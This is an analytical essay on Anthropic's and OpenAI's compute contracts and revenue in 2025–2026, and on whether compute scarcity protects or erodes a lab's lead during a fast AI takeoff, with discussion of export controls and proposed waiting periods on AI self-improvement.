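**Contracts and working chips.** By early September, Anthropic had signed for at least 14.8 GW since the previous October, on top of the 1–2 GW it already had. The figure comes from an analysis by The Information, which 龙 cites in *IPO前的军备竞赛！Anthropic11个月内锁定5170亿美元算力，但仍落后OpenAI*. *Measured AI* estimates that only about 30% of that total will be working by the end of 2026. Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that in September both labs were looking for data centers of just 20–30 MW because large sites were running late.

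### Did the revenue buy the compute?

At the end of 2024, Anthropic had about half as much compute as OpenAI and a sixth as much revenue. Its compute relative to OpenAI's stayed higher than its relative revenue until the spring of 2026. This suggests that revenue was not the main cause of Anthropic's share of compute, which should otherwise have risen after its share of revenue.

Investors paid for much of Anthropic's early compute. The company's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, while its cloud bills were $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion. Even if it had spent all its revenue on compute, it would have needed outside money to cover nearly half of those bills.

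In the first half of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. It also raised $110.8 billion, and at the end of June it still held $131.7 billion of the $141.1 billion it had ever raised. By then, customers were paying for its compute, and the investors' cash mainly reassured the companies signing long leases. OpenAI still needed outside money because its planned compute bill for 2026 exceeded its likely revenue by at least $14 billion, before staff costs.

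Investment and revenue are hard to separate, however, because investors respond to revenue. In late May, around the time its revenue passed OpenAI's, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, above OpenAI's for the first time. Investors reacted within weeks, though getting the chips took months. A successful product can also increase both revenue and investment. Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's tools for programmers and office workers, attracted customers and made investors keener to fund the company.

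#### Contracts signed before the revenue arrived

Some of the compute that Anthropic added in 2026 came from contracts it signed when its revenue run rate was below $10 billion. In November 2025 it agreed to rent about 1 GW from Microsoft and announced its data-center program with Fluidstack. Expected growth led to those deals, but the revenue growth in 2026 came too late to have caused them.

Anthropic signed other contracts after its revenue began to grow rapidly. In April 2026 Amazon agreed to an expansion that aimed to bring 1 GW online by the end of the year. The chips Anthropic rented from SpaceX under the June terms add about 0.5 GW, based on Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 kW per newer chip. The two deals total 1.5 GW, or about 40% of the 3.6 GW Anthropic would gain if it ended the year at 5 GW. The share could be lower if Amazon missed its target, or higher because Anthropic signed further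 SpaceX deals by October. A fast-growing lab could evidently still buy a lot of compute within the year, even in a tight market.

The change in Anthropic's plans is stronger evidence that revenue matters. In December 2025, it told investors it would spend $180 billion on renting servers through 2029. Nine months later, its run rate had grown by $56 billion, and its announced deals could cost $517 billion over about a decade. The second figure covers a longer period, but that alone doesn't explain the increase. Most of the new capacity arrives in 2027 or later, so a comparison that stops at the end of 2026 leaves out most of what this revenue bought.

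#### Compute as a limit on revenue

More compute also brings in more revenue. Parekh reports an estimate that opening the Louisiana campus one month early would bring Anthropic at least $1.3 billion in extra revenue, for about $200 million in rent. The estimate assumes that all 245 MW would start serving customers immediately and that there is enough unmet demand to use it. It works out to about $64 billion a year per gigawatt, more than Anthropic's peak of $50 billion per gigawatt, so it is probably optimistic.

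Compute does not appear to have been the main limit on revenue, since OpenAI entered 2026 with over a third more capacity than Anthropic and still lost its revenue lead within five months. Anthropic could also have served more people by doing less research. According to Downing (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. The shortage that led to outages and usage caps came partly from Anthropic's decision to protect research.

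Anthropic's compute spending per dollar of revenue is low partly because chips are scarce and partly because the company has been somewhat reluctant to buy them. It could have spent more of its revenue on compute, but Fortune quotes Amodei as saying he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center".

### OpenAI's claim of a widening lead

In April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced that its run rate had passed $30 billion, OpenAI sent its investors a memo with the subject line "Compute is the ballgame." According to Kim in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, OpenAI said it had identified more than 8 GW of capacity and planned to have 30 GW by 2030. It expected Anthropic to have 3–4 GW at the end of 2026 and 7–8 GW at the end of 2027, and called its own ramp "materially ahead and widening". Kim agreed, noting that Claude often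 went down under heavy demand, and expected Anthropic to suffer for having ordered too little compute.

The claim about the present was probably correct. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic in April by every estimate, and Epoch AI was almost certain that OpenAI also had more at the end of 2025.

OpenAI's forecast for 2026 now looks wrong. At about 5 GW, Anthropic would finish the year 1–2 GW above OpenAI's estimate, and OpenAI's lead would have shrunk instead of widening. OpenAI couldn't have known about the SpaceX lease, which came a month after the memo, but the error was avoidable because Dylan Patel had already said in March that Anthropic would reach five or six gigawatts. OpenAI also assumed, in effect, that a lab that had ordered too little compute couldn't catch up within the year. Anthropic did so by paying more for short-term capacity.

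OpenAI's prediction that compute would limit products proved more accurate. Anthropic rationed its customers, and its growth slowed in the third quarter, while OpenAI cut prices and increased its revenue by nearly 50%. But Mowshowitz blamed Anthropic's slowdown mainly on weaker models and policies that customers disliked. OpenAI's revenue also stopped growing in the autumn.

OpenAI may still widen its lead in compute, but later and by less than it promised. It has forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, which Epoch AI illustrates with 12 GW, while *Measured AI* projects 9.5 GW for Anthropic. On these numbers, OpenAI would have about 1.3 times Anthropic's compute at the end of 2027, despite having less revenue. The ratio would be 1.6 if Anthropic had only the 7–8 GW in the memo. OpenAI also expects to spend about $750 billion on compute through 2030, while Anthropic has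 contracts for $451.6 billion over roughly the same period. However, OpenAI's figure is a plan, and Anthropic may sign more contracts.

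## Whether rationing protects or erodes a lead during a fast takeoff

In a *takeoff*, AI progress speeds up sharply, for example because AI systems do much of the AI research. A new model can start helping to build its successor almost at once, but chips take months to install and chip factories take years to build. A lab whose revenue jumps during a takeoff may therefore not have time to turn the money into compute.

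### How fast capability and revenue could grow

The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80% of the current acceleration. The speedup estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and it mostly covers tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

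Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculated in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that if AI took over all AI research, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. They based this on past returns to research effort and assumed no other constraints, such as a shortage of compute for experiments. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an AI good enough to replace a lab's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless labs deliberately slow down.

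Revenue would probably grow more slowly than capability, because it depends on chips:

revenue = compute × share of compute serving customers × revenue per gigawatt of inference

If revenue is to grow tenfold in a year while compute triples, the share of compute serving customers and the revenue per gigawatt must together contribute a 3.3-fold increase. Labs can get part of that by moving chips from research to customers, but a lab that already uses 40% of its chips for customers can raise that share at most 2.5-fold, and only once. If the share stays constant, two years of tenfold growth would require revenue per gigawatt to rise 11-fold, from Anthropic's peak of $50 billion to more than $550 billion. Dwarkesh Patel roughly estimates that a gigawatt could run the equivalent of a million office workers, so each would have to bring in $550,000 a year. Customers would also have to find the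 money, since two such years would take Anthropic's revenue from $81 billion to $8.1 trillion, about a quarter of the US economy.

This argument would have been a poor guide to early 2026, when Anthropic's revenue run rate went from $9 billion to $30 billion in a little over three months. It looks better now, since the run rate grew by about a quarter between July and October, an annual rate of 2.4-fold.

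A lab can also borrow against revenue it expects to earn. Dylan Patel thought Anthropic would pay 20% interest to build more capacity. For a gigawatt of capacity that costs $50 billion, the interest would be $10 billion a year, and spreading the cost over five years would add $10 billion a year. The total of $20 billion a year is at most half of what SpaceX charged Google per gigawatt. But borrowing only gets the lab its money sooner, and the chips still take as long to arrive.

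### Six months, two years and five years

Suppose labs A and B each start 2027 with 6 GW and have contracts for another 10 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Lab A then pulls ahead and can spend four times as much as lab B on any chips still for sale, so it gets four-fifths of them. A total of only 1 GW comes up for sale in the first six months, 20 GW within two years, and 170 GW within five. The five-year total is about two-fifths of what the world would add over that period if yearly additions followed Dylan Patel's forecast and then leveled off at 100 GW.

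| Length of takeoff | Held or contracted, each lab | For sale to the two labs | Lab A | Lab B | A ÷ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 11 GW | 1 GW | 11.8 GW | 11.2 GW | 1.05 |
| Two years | 26 GW | 20 GW | 42 GW | 30 GW | 1.4 |
| Five years | 26 GW | 170 GW | 162 GW | 60 GW | 2.7 |

In the six-month case, a fourfold lead in spending produces a 5% lead in compute. Contracts from 2025 and 2026 determine almost all of the compute each lab has, and the lab with more revenue doesn't necessarily have the larger contracts. Forecasts for the end of 2027 put OpenAI's compute at about 1.3 times Anthropic's.

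The quickest way for a lab to get more research compute is to take it from its customers. A lab that uses 40% of its chips for customers can raise its research compute by two-thirds if it stops serving them. It still has to pay rent on the chips, which for 6 GW at $13 billion per gigawatt per year comes to $39 billion over six months. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June, so it could afford this for a while, but a lab with less cash would have to keep serving customers. In a takeoff this short, money may be more useful for replacing lost revenue than for buying chips.

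In the two-year case, most of lab A's gain comes from outbidding others for chips that factories were going to make anyway. Revenue can pay for many new factories and lithography tools only in the five-year case. The 2.7-fold lead also depends on lab A outspending lab B for all five years, which is a strong assumption given that Anthropic and OpenAI swapped places in revenue within 2026.

Hardware limits could also lengthen the takeoff. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that software research may make a more capable AI possible before anyone has enough chips to run it. In its illustration, superintelligence needs 100 times as much compute as human-level AI. A lab whose compute tripled every year would take 4.2 years to grow that much, or 2.3 years if it started with eight times the compute needed for human-level AI. A takeoff slowed this way would leave time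 for a revenue lead to matter.

### What a compute lead is worth when AI does the research

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

In this model, automating research makes a compute lead more valuable. When two labs have equally good human staff, the one with twice the research compute progresses 2^0.45, or about 1.4, times as fast. Once AI systems do all the work, labor runs on chips too, so twice the compute provides twice the labor as well as twice the experiments, and the lab progresses twice as fast.

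The model assumes that extra labor can partly make up for missing experiments, which may be too generous. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that if labor is a poor substitute for compute, progress on a fixed stock of chips can explode only if each discovery makes later ones so much easier that a fixed human staff would eventually cause an explosion too. Few people expect a fixed staff to do that. Chan and colleagues found the evidence mixed, because nobody knows whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs.

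The evidence from Anthropic doesn't settle whether rationing protects or erodes a lead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasoned that doubling the speed of overall progress requires algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labor and experiments matter equally, labor must then speed up by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. She guessed tenfold to allow for the easy ideas running out, which is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report.

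Tadepalli objected that a lab with faster researchers would also give them more chips. Accounting for those extra chips reduced AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute did not explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments still might. If Tadepalli is right, Anthropic's recent acceleration owes more to its chips and less to its models than METR's 80% figure suggests.

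### How scarcity could entrench the leader

When supply is fixed, a leader's spending takes compute away from its rivals. If a takeoff let lab A in the earlier 10 GW example quadruple its spending to $160 billion, the price would double and lab B's compute would halve, from 1.67 GW to 0.83 GW. If AI were doing lab B's research, that research would also progress half as fast. With plentiful supply, lab B would keep its 1.67 GW, which might be enough to train a competitive model.

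For this to happen, lab A has to keep earning more per chip than anyone else and spend the money on compute. Chip owners have to be willing to sell, and the takeoff has to last long enough for the chips to change hands, probably a year or more.

Lab A also has to use its chips well. According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), five companies could spend billions of dollars on a leading model, but three of them, Meta, xAI and Google, were getting little for their money. Money and chips evidently don't guarantee a good model, but if OpenAI and Anthropic can do more with a chip than the other three, they can also pay more for it, which supports the case for entrenchment.

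### How scarcity could hold the leader back

Rivals' contracts protect them most in the first year or two, as the table shows. Quotas would protect rivals for longer, but only if they covered nearly all the chip supply, which they didn't in 2026.

Chip owners with their own AI labs may become less willing to sell compute during a takeoff. If the chips SpaceX rents to Anthropic could do the work of thousands of AI researchers, SpaceX might use its right to take them back at 90 days' notice. Google could likewise keep its TPUs for DeepMind. Their decisions would depend on how good their own models are, since the chips would be wasted on a weak model. The leader might then offer rent high enough that even a rival would accept.

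Scarcity also slows everyone's research, which can shrink a lead in capability even if the follower stays the same number of months behind. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* put Chinese models about eight months behind. If progress runs at ten times its earlier pace, an eight-month lead equals 80 months of progress at the old rate, but if a chip shortage holds the pace to twice the old rate, the same lead equals only 16 months.

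If a takeoff began in 2027, the contracts already signed would probably hold the leader back for the first year. After that, the leader would be more likely to entrench its lead, as more chips come up for sale.

### Whether labs with little compute can keep up

Both arguments assume that compute largely determines who leads. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a lab with a tenth of the leaders' compute could make up the difference by using its compute more efficiently.

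A lab short of chips could invent better methods. DeepSeek has done so, and a lack of chips gives researchers a reason to try risky ideas for saving compute. But testing ideas takes compute, and OpenAI and Google developed many of the most important ideas, including modern Transformer language models and reasoning models. The richest labs also pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs.

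Copying an advance is easier than making it first. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1, and DeepSeek may have used only a tenth of the training compute. However, the leaders can copy too. MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) also still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying doesn't replace much research.

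The most promising method is distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, partly because of distillation. The gains are uneven, though. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a much smaller one, the smaller model scored 93% on a set of math problems, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on hard science questions, compared with R1's 72%.

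Epoch AI guessed that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. If distillation makes a lab four times as efficient, for example, the effective gap falls from tenfold to 2.5-fold. That helps explain how Chinese labs have stayed fairly close.

A takeoff would make it harder to keep up this way. A lab that copies a method still has to train a new model, which might take three months. If the leader were moving at ten times the old pace, it would make two and a half years' worth of progress in that time. The leader could also stop selling access to its best model, which would leave rivals nothing to distill. Lifland and colleagues thought China could probably steal the training recipe for an AI that replaces researchers, and maybe the model itself. But a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many AI researchers, so the stolen knowledge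 would be worth less to it.

### Keeping the best model inside the lab

In spring 2026 Anthropic's engineers could use Mythos for all their work, while outsiders could use it only for cybersecurity. A lab that restricts a model this way does research faster than its competitors and keeps them from copying the model.

Holding back its best model also reduces a lab's revenue. Suppose a lab serves customers with 2 GW, and holding back the model cuts its annual revenue per gigawatt from $50 billion to $25 billion. The lab loses $50 billion a year, enough to rent 3.3 GW at $15 billion per gigawatt a year. Over several years, it could lose its lead in compute as a result. Over six months, it loses $25 billion, but if only 1 GW is available to rent, it could not have spent most of that money on compute anyway. Rationing therefore reduces how much compute a lab gives up by keeping a model internal,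 particularly in a short takeoff.

Dwarkesh Patel worried that governments could accidentally widen the gap between the models a lab uses internally and those the public can use. If a rule delayed public release by six months but allowed internal use, a lab making three to six years of progress in a year would get 1.5 to 3 years ahead of what the public could use. He thought limits on internal use would be better.

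### When governments decide who gets compute

US export controls stop Chinese labs from freely buying the best AI chips, however much they earn. Dylan Patel estimated that China accounted for 30–35% of the compute added worldwide in 2022, but less than 10% by 2026. He attributed the shift partly to American investors being more willing to bet on startups.

He expected China to have at most 30 GW in 2028, including 5–10 GW of domestic chips made that year. It could add 50 GW in 2029, but if most of those chips were domestic, they might provide only as much computing power as 20 GW of American chips. In that case, the leading US lab could have more computing power in 2028 than all of China in 2029. Export controls would matter enormously in a takeoff that ended by 2028, and much less in one that lasted into the 2030s. The controls can also leave more chips for American labs, as happened in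 late 2026, when a US export order created a temporary surplus.

A government could issue priority orders, which tell suppliers whom to serve first. Congress gave US presidents this power for national defense in the Defense Production Act of 1950, which it must renew periodically. Such an order would work like a quota, except that the government would choose who gets the chips. An order to Nvidia could redirect chips within months, even though TSMC's factories in Taiwan are outside US jurisdiction.

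American antitrust law does little to protect rivals from being outbid. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a case about a sawmill accused of bidding up the price of logs, the Supreme Court required proof that the buyer was losing money on the products it made from the logs and would probably recover the loss later. A lab that earns $50 billion from compute costing $15 billion isn't losing money. Exclusive deals, such as Nvidia's for the Ohio site, may be easier to challenge, but a case could easily take longer than the takeoff.

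In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that includes speed limits on AI improving itself. Labs would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reported that Anthropic had adopted a 14-day wait for now and had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January.

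In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waiting periods in a takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and the 14-day wait by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

If only Anthropic waits, it loses roughly 37 days to a rival moving at the same speed, which at ten times the old pace is a year's worth of progress. If every lab waits 60 days, no lab falls behind, and the world has time to install about 17 GW more AI chips at the rate expected for 2027. Most of those chips would go to labs that already had contracts, so a wait this short would do little for a lab that has revenue but no contracts.

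A longer slowdown would give companies more time to turn revenue into compute. Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore require an international agreement. A slowdown of that length would also give China time to expand its chip production. Amodei opposes a pause and wants to keep the export controls.

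Tadepalli's argument is a reason to limit research compute directly. A lab at the limit could still buy chips to serve customers, but its extra revenue would no longer speed up its research.
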